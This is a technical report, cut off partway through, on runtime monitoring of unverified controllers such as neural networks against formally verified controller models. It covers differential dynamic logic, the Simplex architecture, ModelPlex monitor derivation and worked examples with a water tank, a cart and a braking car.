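# Runtime monitoring of unverified controllers against a verified controller model

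## Controllers, models and the set of allowed actions

Runtime monitoring against a verified controller model lets a car, robot, aircraft or other machine run under a mathematical safety guarantee even though nobody has proved anything about the software that steers it. Engineers write a model, much simpler than this software, that lists the safe choices in each situation, and they prove beforehand that every sequence of such choices keeps the machine safe. While the machine runs, a small program checks each decision of the steering software against the list. It passes decisions on the list to the motors, brakes or valves and replaces any other decision with an action already proved safe.

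The method belongs to formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs, and takes much of its vocabulary from control engineering. The *plant* is the physical system under control, such as a car on a road or the water in a tank, and differential equations usually describe it. The *controller* is the software that reads the sensors, picks an action and holds it until the next reading. Each round of sensing, deciding and acting is a *control cycle*. An *untrusted controller* is one that nobody has proved anything about, though it may still be excellent.

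### Why the controller itself resists proof

The obvious alternative is to prove the steering software safe directly. This is hard for neural networks, even when the proof concerns only the network. In an annual competition, verification tools receive a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit. They must either prove that every allowed input produces an output that meets the condition or find an input that does not. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) write in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a report on this year's round, that neural network verification "remains an open problem" despite years of effort.

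A controller is even harder to verify, because its output changes the plant's state, which then becomes the controller's next input. Existing tools can verify this closed loop only for small systems. *Closing the Loop* (2026) tests a new tool on a standard suite of 12 problems from nine neural control systems. One of the largest systems is an airplane model with 12 state variables.

Conventional code can also be hard to verify. Autoware is an open-source driving system that runs on real vehicles. Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, set out to verify Autoware's controller, which steers the car along a planned path. Its speed control is based on a standard feedback rule, but the implementation adds filtering and calculations on past values, and Ishii left it in the model as a black box. The trigonometric functions in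 the steering equations still made proofs difficult, so the finished proof covers a simpler model that abstracts them away.

A controller simple enough to verify is easy to find but usually performs poorly. For example, a car that always brakes is safe but impractical. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) uses this example to explain the purpose of a neural network, which can learn to balance braking against the other things one wants from a car.

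### Proving a set of actions instead of a controller

A *control envelope* is a controller model that gives a set of allowed actions for each state of the plant, whereas an ordinary controller is a function that returns a single action. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) defines the envelope as a relation E between states and control inputs, where the pair (x, u) belongs to E if the envelope allows input u in state x. The task is to find a relation E such that *every* controller whose choices stay within E keeps the plant safe, so that no particular controller needs its own proof.

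One proof about E then covers a whole family of controllers, including those not yet written. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2023) point out in *CESAR* that a single verification result can therefore serve several implementations tuned for different goals. They add that the approach can handle industrial controllers that are too complex to verify directly, since the envelope has to model only what matters for safety. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of train software, where an envelope that enforces the speed limit leaves the operator free to save fuel in whatever way suits the day's conditions.

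In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial on designs that filter the output of an unverified controller, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) note that the safety proof gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex and doesn't have to be repeated after a software update. They also warn that this doesn't justify installing any controller at all, because one that constantly strays outside the envelope would leave the machine running on substitute actions most of the time, making it safe but not very useful.

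A *fallback action* is one that engineers have proved safe in advance. It replaces the untrusted controller's choice when that choice lies outside the envelope. This works only if the envelope contains at least one action in every state the machine can reach. Kabra and colleagues therefore make non-emptiness a separate requirement on every envelope, alongside safety.

### A water tank as a hybrid program

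*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) illustrates the method with a water tank. The water level is x, and the tank overflows if x exceeds a maximum m. A controller measures the level from time to time and adjusts an inlet valve and an outlet valve. It must keep 0 ≤ x ≤ m at all times.

They write the system as a *hybrid program*, a notation in which computer steps and physical motion stand side by side. It is the program notation of *differential dynamic logic*, or dL, a logic for proving properties of such programs. A first attempt at the controller looks like this:

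```
(vin := 1 ∪ vin := 0); (vout := 1 ∪ vout := 0)
```

The sign `:=` assigns a value, here 1 for an open valve and 0 for a closed one. `∪` denotes a choice between two alternatives, and the semicolon puts one step after another. The program leaves open which alternative is taken because the proof is meant to hold for both.

Valves are more detail than the safety question needs. What counts is the net flow f into the tank, in litres per second, with negative values for draining. If each pipe carries at most one litre per second, the controller becomes:

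```
f := ∗; ?(−1 ≤ f ≤ 1)
```

The assignment `f := ∗` gives f an arbitrary real number. The question mark introduces a test. If the condition holds, the run continues; otherwise, it is discarded. An envelope in dL is usually written as an arbitrary choice followed by a test that defines the set of allowed actions.

Next comes the plant:

```
f := ∗; ?(−1 ≤ f ≤ 1); {x′ = f & x ≥ 0}
```

Here x′ is the rate at which the level changes, and the equation x′ = f sets it equal to the chosen flow. The condition after the `&` is the *domain* of the equation. The motion may last for any length of time, including zero, but only while the domain condition holds. This condition expresses the physical fact that a tank cannot hold a negative amount of water.

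So far the controller acts only once. A program inside `( … )∗` repeats any number of times, including zero, so the controller can run for any number of cycles. But the water could still run for an hour between two readings. To prevent this, Mitsch and Platzer add a stopwatch t, which resets to zero in each cycle and runs at rate t′ = 1, and they add the constraint t ≤ ε to the domain. The constant ε is the longest time that may pass before the controller acts again. Cycles can be shorter than ε and can vary in length.

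One thing remains wrong. The test allows an inflow of one litre per second even when the tank is full. The room left in the tank is m − x, and a steady flow f adds at most f·ε before the next decision. Safety therefore requires f·ε ≤ m − x, and dividing by ε gives the upper limit in the finished model, written here with a name for each half of the cycle:

```
ctrl:         f := ∗; ?(−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε)
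plant:        t := 0; {t′ = 1, x′ = f & t ≤ ε ∧ x ≥ 0}
whole model:  (ctrl; plant)∗
```

If a tank holds 10 litres and the longest cycle is 2 seconds, the envelope at a level of 9 litres contains every flow from −1 to 0.5. A flow of 0.4 is allowed if an untrusted controller requests it. A flow of 0.8 is outside the envelope because it could raise the level to 10.6 litres by the next reading. Closing both valves (f = 0) is allowed at every level between 0 and m, so it can serve as the fallback action.

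At 4 litres the upper limit is 3 litres per second, which is more than the inlet pipe can deliver. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, because it only means that the proof covers some actions that the hardware can't perform. The guarantee would also hold for a narrower envelope, as long as it allowed at least one action at every level.

### After all runs, after some run

A program with open choices has many possible runs from the same starting state, and dL has two kinds of formula for describing them. The *box* formula [α]ψ means that the condition ψ holds after all runs of the program α. The *diamond* formula ⟨α⟩ψ means that ψ holds after at least one run. Each can be expressed using the other and negation, because some run ends in ψ exactly when not all runs end outside ψ.

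Safety calls for the box. With the whole tank program abbreviated as *tank*, the claim to prove is

```
0 ≤ x ≤ m ∧ ε > 0  →  [tank] (0 ≤ x ≤ m)
```

This formula means that if the level starts within bounds and ε is positive, then the level is within bounds after every run. The differential equation may stop at any instant up to ε, so this includes moments during a cycle as well as its end. A diamond in place of the box would be of little use because it would establish only that some sequence of choices avoids an overflow.

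A monitor has to establish whether the model could have produced one concrete decision by the controller. At 9 litres, some run of `f := ∗; ?(−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε)` ends with f = 0.4, so that decision fits the model, but no run ends with f = 0.8. A diamond formula expresses this check, since it requires only one such run. A box formula would require every run to end with the chosen flow, which is never true at 9 litres because the envelope contains many flows. Evaluating a diamond formula about a program is too slow and awkward for a running machine, and Mitsch and Platzer's main contribution was a method that uses proof to turn such formulas into plain arithmetic.

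A box formula can be true vacuously, because a failed test removes the run and a claim about all runs is true when no runs are left. For example, [?false]ψ holds for any ψ. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) shows two less obvious forms of this mistake in a model of an automated car that must stop for obstacles. In one, the assumptions about the surroundings let the obstacle's position change in each cycle so that the car can always still stop, and a controller that never brakes passes the proof because the obstacle keeps moving out of its way. In the other, the assumptions are so strict that the car can only brake, so the proof establishes nothing about the controller. Selvaraj and colleagues rule out both errors by proving conditions, which relate the assumptions to the loop invariant, the central piece of the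 safety proof.

The tank model also relies on removed runs, but legitimately, because the water level in a real tank can't fall below zero. Its test allows draining at full rate when the tank is almost empty, and only the domain x ≥ 0 keeps the level from going negative. A car's position has no such physical limit. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) introduces dL with a toy car whose position p must stay positive and whose controller sets the velocity v directly, at least once every T seconds. The envelope itself, `v := ∗; ?(p + T·v > 0)`, must therefore keep p positive.

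### The safety proof

The tank program can repeat its loop without limit, so nobody can check its runs one by one. The proof uses induction. A *loop invariant* is a condition J that holds at the start and that every control cycle preserves. With φ for the initial condition, ψ for the safety condition and α for one cycle, three things need proof:

- φ → J: the invariant holds at the start.
- J → [α]J: if the invariant holds before a cycle, it holds after every possible run of that cycle.
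- J → ψ: whenever the invariant holds, the system is safe.

For the tank, the invariant 0 ≤ x ≤ m is enough. The proof can assume ε > 0 throughout because the program never changes ε. The invariant is part of the initial condition and identical to the safety condition, so only the middle line remains to be proved.

Suppose a cycle begins at some level x₀ between 0 and m. The controller picks an f that passes the test, and after t seconds the level is x₀ + f·t, with t at most ε. If f is zero or negative, the level has not risen, so it is still at most m. If f is positive, then f·t ≤ f·ε ≤ m − x₀, where the second inequality is the test multiplied by ε, and so x₀ + f·t ≤ m. The lower bound comes from the domain. This proof holds for any number of cycles, whereas tools that compute the reachable states step by step can cover only a finite time.

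Most systems need an invariant that is stronger than the safety condition. The tank does not, because a change of flow takes effect at once. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It satisfies the safety condition because it has not hit the wall, but no controller can prevent the collision. A vehicle's invariant must therefore include the braking distance. For a train at position p with speed v and braking power B, which must stop before a point e, Kabra and colleagues give the invariant e − p > v²/(2B). Finding such a condition is often the creative part of the work. KeYmaera X, the theorem prover for dL, checks the invariant, but a person usually supplies it.

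The tank proof used only one fact about the controller, the inequality f ≤ (m − x)/ε, so it holds however the controller chooses f. A controller that fills at no more than half the permitted rate is therefore safe, as Mitsch and Platzer note, and so is one that acts more often than every ε seconds, but not one that acts less often. A neural network trained to keep the water warm would also be safe if it acted at least every ε seconds and each flow it chose satisfied the inequality.

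### What the proof leaves open

That proviso is hard to satisfy because the theorem concerns a hybrid program a few lines long, while the tank's actual controller is compiled code or a trained network and the tank itself is a physical system. Platzer distinguishes two mismatches in the lecture slides *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation*. The control model may differ from the implementation, and the plant model may differ from real physics.

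In principle, a further proof could extend the safety theorem to the real system by showing that the system only reaches states that the model can also reach. But such a proof needs an exact description of the real system, and Mitsch and Platzer point out that nobody has one. The equation x′ = f ignores disturbances in the pipes and the effect of the water level on the flow, and a valve can always stick.

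A monitor has to treat the two mismatches differently. It can read the controller's choice of f before any valve moves, so it can test the value against the envelope in time to replace it, without knowing how the controller works. It can detect a mismatch between the physical system and the model only after the water has entered the tank, by comparing the measured level with the level the model predicts.

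Ishii's work on Autoware illustrates how large the gap between a controller and its verified model can be in practice. The theorem is about staying close to the planned path and reaching each target point at roughly the right speed. Ishii ran the real controller on simulated drives through a map of the Shinjuku district of Tokyo, cut the recordings into more than 2,600 stretches, each ending at a target point, and checked every step against the model's constraints. With a tolerance of 0.2 metres in position and 0.8 metres per second in speed, 83.9 percent of the stretches satisfied the model throughout and reached the target. Another 9.4 percent began in a state that the theorem does not cover. In the remaining 6.8 percent or so, the controller broke a constraint along the way, and this share rose to 11.5 percent in a simulator with more detailed physics.

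Every stretch that satisfied all the constraints reached its target, as expected from the theorem. Some stretches that broke a constraint also reached their targets, which is possible because breaking a constraint means only that the proof no longer applies. Ishii checked the recorded logs after each drive, so the monitor could not intervene. Ishii left for future work the use of the monitor to enforce safety during a drive.

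## From the 1990s: switching between an untrusted controller and a trusted backup

Engineers were overriding untrusted controllers on running machines long before anyone derived the checks that trigger an override from a dL proof. The best-known design is the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the early 1990s. A complex controller runs the plant while a simple, trusted backup could still keep it safe, and the backup takes over before the plant reaches a state where it no longer could.

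### Upgrading a plant that has to keep running

Switching to a trusted backup was originally meant to make software upgrades safe. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose research department had found a way to improve yield and quality. The line manager did not want to use it, because the technician who wrote the control code had left and the last attempt to change that code had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars.

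Engineers usually protected against computer faults by running copies of one program on several computers and acting on the majority's output. But every copy has the same bugs, and voting makes the program hard to upgrade. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the others outvote the new program; if they upgrade a majority and the new program has a bug, the system fails. Sha and colleagues therefore stopped requiring redundant controllers to agree. Two controllers may give different outputs as long as both keep the plant within the same requirements.

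A Simplex system consists of an untrusted controller, a backup, and a monitor that selects which of the two drives the plant. In the 1995 design, a trusted "safety unit" contains the backup and handles all communication between the untrusted controller and the rest of the system, so it can cut that controller off. The safety unit can also have a higher priority on the processor, which prevents a new program stuck in a loop from starving the backup of computing time. A new controller at first receives live data and computes outputs that the system monitors but doesn't use. It gets control of the plant only after those outputs have settled.

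Sha and colleagues demonstrated this with a personal computer that balanced an inverted pendulum. They invited the audience to rewrite the control software while it ran and add any bugs they liked. The changes could improve the balancing but could not make it worse. A second prototype, with three computers, also withstood sabotage by someone with full administrator rights on one of them.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the general principle with a sorting program. A fast program that nobody can verify may rearrange a list but not alter its items. A verified routine then checks that the result is in order, and if it is wrong or late, a slow, verified program sorts the list instead. In control, unlike sorting, there is often no way to tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha argues that a command need not be correct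 to be safe to execute, as long as it leads to a state from which the backup can still stabilise the plant.

This works only if faults in the untrusted software cannot corrupt the backup or the monitor, and if the backup always runs on time. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, address both conditions for neural networks, whose response times vary a lot on ordinary operating systems. They run the network and the backup on the same chip but in separate virtual machines, and a small supervising program divides processors and memory between them. If the network misses a deadline, the backup can take over.

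### The states from which the backup can recover

The monitor needs a description of the states the backup can handle. In control engineering, a controller's *region of attraction* is the set of states from which it is certain to bring the plant back to its target. Simplex needs the part of that region from which the plant also stays safe on the way back. This report calls that part the *recoverable region*.

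The classical way to find such a region uses a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity V that behaves like energy. V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it falls whenever the backup is in control. If the plant starts in the set of states with V ≤ c, for some value c, it stays in that set while the backup is in control.

Take a cart on a rail that ends 1 metre to either side of the middle. Its position is p, its velocity is v, and the backup sets the acceleration to −p − 2v, which pulls the cart towards the middle and damps its motion. A suitable function is

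```
V  = 1.5p² + pv + 0.5v²
V′ = 3pv + v² + (p + v)(−p − 2v) = −p² − v²
```

The second line follows from p′ = v and v′ = −p − 2v. As required, V′ is negative except when the cart is at rest in the middle. Engineers can calculate V when the plant and backup together obey a linear equation x′ = Ax. They choose a positive definite matrix Q, solve AᵀP + PA = −Q for P, and set V = xᵀPx. The cart's V comes from using the identity matrix for Q.

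The largest value of c that keeps the region on the rail is 1, because at the end of the rail, where p = 1, the smallest value of V is 1, at v = −1. With c = 1, the region contains outward speeds up to about 0.72 metres per second at half a metre to the right of the middle.

Solving the cart's equations shows that, from the same position, the backup can stop the cart before the end of the rail at any outward speed up to about 1.65 metres per second. A monitor that uses the Lyapunov region would therefore take control away at less than half that speed. The machine is safe either way, but this monitor restricts the untrusted controller more than necessary.

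*Reachability analysis* can regain some of this room. Software computes a tube that contains every state the plant can pass through from a set of starting states. If the tube stays safe and ends inside a region already known to be recoverable, such as the cart's ellipse, then all those starting states are recoverable too. The resulting region need not be an ellipse. However, the software encloses each set in a slightly larger, simpler shape, and these errors build up from step to step. Accurate tubes also take a long time to compute, so this usually has to be done before the machine runs. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, needed about 100 minutes on a laptop for one setting of one backup controller.

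Another option is to design the backup with its region in mind. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) criticises existing backup designs for setting no real-time deadline for getting the plant out of danger. A large region is less useful if the backup recovers so slowly that the machine cannot do its job.

### When control returns

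After switching to the backup, the monitor must determine when to return control to the untrusted controller. If it did so as soon as the danger had passed, a persistent fault could push the plant straight back to the boundary, and the two controllers could alternate rapidly. Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can itself make a system unstable. One remedy is to keep the backup in control for a minimum time. Another is to set a stricter threshold for returning than for leaving. For example, the cart's monitor might switch to the backup when V is about to exceed 1 and switch back only when V has fallen to 0.8.

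### Testing the state or testing the action

A monitor can check the current state alone or together with the action that the untrusted controller has just chosen. For example, a car is 50 metres from a wall and travelling towards it at 20 metres per second. It can brake at 5 metres per second squared and accelerate at up to 2, and the control cycle lasts 0.5 seconds. The car needs v²/(2·5) metres to stop from speed v. The table shows the situation at the next decision for three possible actions.

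| Action for 0.5 s | Distance left | Speed | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 39.75 m | 21 m/s | 44.1 m |
| Coast | 40 m | 20 m/s | 40 m |
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 40.625 m | 17.5 m/s | 30.625 m |

A test on the state has to allow for every action the untrusted controller might take, including full acceleration. After half a second of full acceleration, the car could no longer stop in time, so the monitor must switch to braking even if the controller would not have accelerated. A test on the action lets the car coast, because a car that starts braking half a second later still stops just at the wall. A real design would add a margin. At this speed, the state test switches to braking at any distance below 54.35 metres, while the action test allows coasting down to 50 metres.

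For a chosen acceleration a, distance d, braking power B and longest cycle ε, the action test is

```
d − (v·ε + a·ε²/2)  ≥  (v + a·ε)²/(2B)
```

as long as the car is still moving forward at the end of the cycle. The left side is the distance remaining after one cycle, and the right side is the distance then needed to stop. The state test is the same inequality with the maximum acceleration in place of a.

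Simplex systems have used both state tests and action tests. In many descriptions, the monitor checks the plant's state, but in Sha's 2008 account it tests the action by checking the state that a command would lead to. ModelPlex also tests the action. An action test is more permissive, but the monitor must be able to intercept each command before it reaches the motors or brakes.

### Run-time assurance in aircraft

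Sha's main practical example is the Boeing 777, which has two sets of flight control software. The normal controller is new and complex. The secondary controller uses control laws that Boeing developed for the 747. By 2008 these laws had been in service for more than 25 years, and trust in them rests on that experience as well as on analysis. In Sha's reading, the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of states that the older laws can stabilise.

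Aviation engineers call the general pattern *run-time assurance*. One well-known example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which entered service on the US Air Force's F-16 fighters in 2014. Here the untrusted controller is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious. The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. It takes over only when this escape manoeuvre is about to lose its safety margin above the ground, then flies the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so the designers made the system intervene as late as they safely could.

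The standards organisation ASTM International turned the pattern into a standard practice, F3269. The first edition, from 2017, covered unmanned aircraft, and the 2021 revision extended the scope to aircraft systems in general. The standard describes how to bound the behaviour of a complex function with a monitor and a recovery function that engineers can assure by conventional means. It is voluntary, so an aviation authority still has to accept its use in any certification.

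Simplex is one way to build such a system. *Safety filters* change an unsafe command as little as possible, which usually means solving an optimisation problem in every cycle. *Blending* mixes the commands of both controllers and gives the backup more weight as danger grows. Jäger and colleagues point out that blended commands can cancel each other. For example, if one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, the average command steers straight into the tree.

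### Where the switching condition comes from, and whether the model fits

When they presented ModelPlex, Mitsch and Platzer objected that Simplex assumes a backup verified by some other method and has no systematic way to derive a provably correct monitor. They also objected that Simplex and related designs assume the plant behaves exactly as its model does.

The first objection is now much weaker. Mitsch and Platzer themselves acknowledge that related approaches derive switching conditions from models, and the cart's condition V ≤ 1 is a simple example. Later Simplex designs compute their conditions from Lyapunov functions, reachability analysis, or *barrier certificates*, which are functions whose values separate safe states from unsafe ones. The kind of evidence still differs. ModelPlex constructs the monitor and a proof of its correctness inside a theorem prover, whereas Jäger and colleagues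 rely on numerical software that bounds its own errors.

The second objection still stands, and Sha has made the same point. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) write in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change the plant's dynamics so much that the original Simplex design no longer works. If the cart's motor loses half its force, the region V ≤ 1, which was correct for the undamaged cart, no longer guarantees anything, and a monitor that only evaluates V would not detect the failure. *RSimplex* extends the architecture to handle software and physical failures that occur together.

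### Several backups for one robot

Jäger and colleagues measured how much the fit between model and plant matters, though their main aim was to give the untrusted controller more room by using several backups with different recoverable regions. They tested a wheeled delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of a planned path. The robot has two backups, which use the same path-following rule with different settings. One drives at 1 metre per second and has the larger recoverable region, while the other drives at 1.5 metres per second and tends to recover faster.

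They also made the region depend on the curvature of the path. A robot on a left-hand bend can recover from different positions than one on a right-hand bend, so a region valid for every bend is small. They therefore precomputed a separate region for each narrow range of curvatures. At runtime the monitor estimates the range of curvatures on the path ahead and keeps only the states that are recoverable for every curvature in that range.

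In each cycle, the monitor predicts the state that the untrusted controller's command would lead to and searches for a backup whose region contains that state. If it finds one, it lets the command through and stores that backup. Otherwise, it blocks the command and switches to the backup stored in the previous cycle. If the previous cycle's prediction was correct, the robot is now in that backup's region, so the backup can still recover it.

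In simulations that used the same equations as the design, this worked when predicting only one cycle, or 0.05 seconds, ahead. Jäger and colleagues reversed the untrusted controller's steering for three seconds in each of 1,000 runs per setup, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres from the path. With both backups available, the untrusted controller kept control until the robot was on average 0.44 metres off the path, slightly farther than with the faster backup alone (0.39 metres) or the slower one alone (0.41 metres).

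On the physical robot, with wheel slip and sensor noise, predicting one cycle ahead failed badly. The largest deviations on circular tracks ranged from 5.4 to 11.4 metres, depending on the setup. Predicting 10 cycles ahead kept the robot within the limit when it had only one backup. When it had both backups and switched directly to the faster one, it still broke the limit on two of three tracks, deviating by up to 1.11 metres. Only predicting 15 cycles ahead kept every setup safe, with a largest deviation of 0.68 metres.

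Jäger and colleagues then let a neural network, trained to imitate a human driver, steer the robot along an urban test track. With a prediction of 12 cycles, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of the path in three runs, and the backups intervened briefly about once per run. The computation took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 at most in a 50-millisecond cycle. But the proof covers only the idealised equations, and the researchers found the longer prediction by trial, so safety on the real robot depends on testing. They leave a certified margin for slip and delays to future work.

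### Cooperation between the two sides

Traditional designs don't let the trusted side use anything the untrusted side produces. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, including Sha, (2026) relax this rule for self-driving cars. They start from an earlier design, Perception Simplex, in which a verifiable laser-based detector looks for obstacles that the car's neural network has missed. Geometry guarantees that it detects any obstacle above a minimum height, which increases with distance. This guarantee sets a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. The car can respond to a missed obstacle only by stopping fully, and the detector has no lane information, so the car also stops for obstacles it would have passed safely.

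Synergistic Simplex gives the trusted side the neural network's estimate of the lane boundaries. The car still brakes for an obstacle in its own lane but only releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane. Bansal and colleagues argue that, as long as lane detection is independent of obstacle detection, this preserves the original guarantee, which covers only failures of obstacle detection. They exclude from the trusted side anything that feeds into the network's obstacle detector, because a single fault there could cause errors on both sides.

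They tested this in the driving simulator CARLA, with ten runs per design. They made the network miss obstacles by replaying its commands from an empty road. With an obstacle in a neighbouring lane, Perception Simplex completed the route once and the new design seven times, without collisions. With an obstacle in the car's own lane, the network alone crashed every time, and both protected designs stopped every time.

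The new design allows more progress than Perception Simplex, but it is more likely to lead to a system failure when lane detection and obstacle detection both fail. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault leads to a system failure on its own, f₂ the probability that an unprotected missed obstacle does, and f₃ the probability that a lane fault misleads the trusted side. If both faults occur, the failure probability is f₁ under Perception Simplex and f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ under the new design. With all three at 0.5, for illustration, it rises from 0.5 to 0.625, compared with 0.75 with no protection. Bansal and colleagues treat this case as outside the guarantee of either design. Excluding it is formally correct but relies heavily on the assumption that the two faults are independent, and in their experiment one neural network produces both the lane estimates and the obstacle detections. The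 guarantee also assumes working sensors and stationary obstacles.

Sending information from the trusted side to the untrusted controller carries less risk. When the trusted side rejects an action, it can send the reason as a constraint, such as the position of the missed obstacle, and request another action. If the new action passes the same check, the car executes it; otherwise it executes the fallback action, so the guarantee is unchanged. In a second simulator, nuPlan, the car completed its route in 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its own lane. Success depended on the planner starting a lane change before the car entered the zone where the trusted side brakes. The driving network in CARLA cannot accept such constraints, so Bansal and colleagues have not yet tested communication in both directions in one car.

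## 2014 to 2016: deriving the check on each action from the safety proof

In the designs described so far, engineers had to find a switching condition for each machine. This is easy for a cart on a rail or a car facing a wall, but much harder for a vehicle whose controller has several modes and a dozen variables. A monitor with a wrong condition gives no protection. ModelPlex uses a theorem prover to derive the condition from a hybrid program already proved safe. The result is an arithmetic formula that a computer can evaluate in every control cycle.

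Mitsch and Platzer presented the method at a conference in 2014, when a person still had to guide many of the derivations. In their 2016 article, they fully automated the derivation of the *controller monitor*. This monitor checks that the model allows the action the controller has just chosen before the system carries it out.

### Two monitors that react too late

Suppose the water tank holds m = 1 litre, the longest cycle is ε = 2 seconds, and an untrusted controller always requests an inflow of 0.2 litres per second. The tank starts empty and the controller takes a reading every two seconds. The first three readings are 0, 0.4 and 0.8 litres. By the fourth, 1.2 litres have flowed in, which is 0.2 litres more than the tank holds.

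The simplest monitor would test the safety condition 0 ≤ x ≤ m at every reading. It accepts the first three levels, but the tank begins to overflow one second after the third reading, and the monitor reacts one second after that. Platzer dismisses this monitor in the lecture slides because the system is already unsafe once the safety condition fails.

Testing the loop invariant can also detect a problem too late, even though the invariant is often stronger than the safety condition and so fails earlier. For the tank the two are identical, so nothing improves. The car from the earlier example, 50 metres from a wall at 20 metres per second, satisfies its invariant because it needs only 40 metres to stop. If its controller then accelerates for half a second, the car has 39.75 metres left and needs 44.1. The monitor detects the violation well before the crash, but too late for the brakes to prevent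 it. The safety proof no longer applies, because it covers only cycles that begin with the invariant satisfied.

Mitsch and Platzer add that the invariant describes what stays true while the model runs, so it gives no information about how the real controller behaves. The condition 0 ≤ x ≤ m doesn't include f, so at 0.8 litres it gives the same result whether the controller chooses to drain the tank or fill it. A useful check has to relate the current state to the action the controller chooses in that state.

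### From a pair of states to a formula

A *state* gives a value to every variable. The controller monitor compares the state ν before the controller decides with the state ν̃ after it has decided but before any valve moves. In the tank, the two states have the same water level but may differ in f.

Every hybrid program α has a *transition relation*, written ρ(α). It contains the pair (ν, ω) if some run of α that starts in ν ends in ω. The relation for a long program follows from those of its parts:

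- For `f := ∗`, it contains all pairs of states that differ at most in the value of f.
- For a test `?C`, it contains each state in which C is true, paired with itself.
- For `α; β`, it contains the pairs that α and β connect through some state in between.
- For `α ∪ β`, it contains every pair that belongs to either program.
- For a differential equation, it contains the pairs that a solution connects without leaving the domain.

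The monitor must check that (ν, ν̃) belongs to ρ(ctrl), where ctrl is the controller half of the model. At 0.8 litres, ρ(ctrl) contains the pair that ends with f = 0.1 but not the one that ends with f = 0.2. But ρ(ctrl) is infinite, so a program cannot look up pairs in it.

Mitsch and Platzer therefore express membership as a formula. They give each variable a second, unused copy marked with a plus sign, which holds the variable's value in the later state. For the tank these copies are x⁺, f⁺ and t⁺. The letter R will stand for the condition that all variables have their recorded values:

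```
R:       x = x⁺ ∧ f = f⁺ ∧ t = t⁺
⟨α⟩ R:   some run of α ends in the recorded values
```

Their *state-relation lemma* applies to any two states ν and ω that agree on every variable α never writes. The pair (ν, ω) belongs to ρ(α) if and only if ⟨α⟩R is true when the plain variables take their values from ν and the plus variables take theirs from ω.

To prove the first direction, suppose some run of α leads from ν to ω. The program never reads or writes the plus variables, so the same run is possible with the values of ω stored in them, and at its end every variable equals its recorded value. Conversely, suppose some run from ν ends with all recorded values matched. Its end state then agrees with ω on the variables that α writes. The run leaves all other variables as they were in ν, where they agree with ω by assumption, so it ends in ω.

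### Why a stricter formula is still sound

⟨α⟩R is already a perfect monitor in principle, but it still contains a program with free choices and perhaps a loop and differential equations. Evaluating it directly would delay the machine, because it would require searching through possible runs and solving any equations before each action.

Mitsch and Platzer instead look for an arithmetic formula F that *implies* the exact condition, so a monitor that checks F never accepts an action that the model forbids. F may be false for some actions that the model allows. In those cases, the machine uses its fallback action unnecessarily, which reduces performance but not safety.

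For the tank, the formula −1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/(2ε) would be sound in this sense, although at 0.8 litres it would refuse a safe flow of 0.08. Even the formula "false" would be sound, but the machine would then run on fallback actions forever. A formula that is too permissive is dangerous. For example, −1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ 1 follows from the exact condition whenever that condition's upper limit is at most 1, but does not imply it. At 0.8 litres it would accept the flow of 0.2 that makes the tank overflow.

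This freedom lets the derivation replace a complicated condition with a simpler, stricter one. For the controller monitor, the chain runs as follows, where H is the domain of the differential equation:

```
the whole model can lead from the first state to the second
  ⇔   ⟨(ctrl; plant)∗⟩ R       state-relation lemma
  ⇐   ⟨ctrl; plant⟩ R          loop elimination
  ⇐   ⟨ctrl⟩ (R ∧ H)           skipping the differential equation
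  ⇐   F                        rewriting into arithmetic
```

*Loop elimination* is the statement that ⟨α⟩φ implies ⟨α∗⟩φ. If one round of the loop can reach φ, then some number of rounds can. The formal proof uses an axiom that unrolls the loop:

```
⟨α∗⟩φ  ↔  φ ∨ ⟨α⟩⟨α∗⟩φ
```

A loop can reach φ either by stopping immediately or by completing a round and continuing from there. If a single round reaches φ, the loop can stop after it, so the right-hand side of the axiom is true. The converse does not hold, because some states take two rounds to reach. Excluding those states has no important effect on a monitor that runs in every cycle, because it only has to check one round at a time.

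The next step uses the fact that a differential equation may run for any length of time, including zero. A run of length zero changes nothing and requires only that the domain condition H is true at that instant. So if H and φ are both true now, then ⟨x′ = θ & H⟩φ is true, whatever the right-hand side θ is. This suits the controller monitor, which acts before the plant has moved. It also avoids solving the differential equation, so Mitsch and Platzer could derive a controller monitor for one of the case studies, a ground robot, even though its equations have no solution that the prover can use.

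### The theorem and its assumptions

The controller monitor theorem applies to models of the form (ctrl; plant)∗, where the plant is a differential equation with domain H. It has four assumptions:

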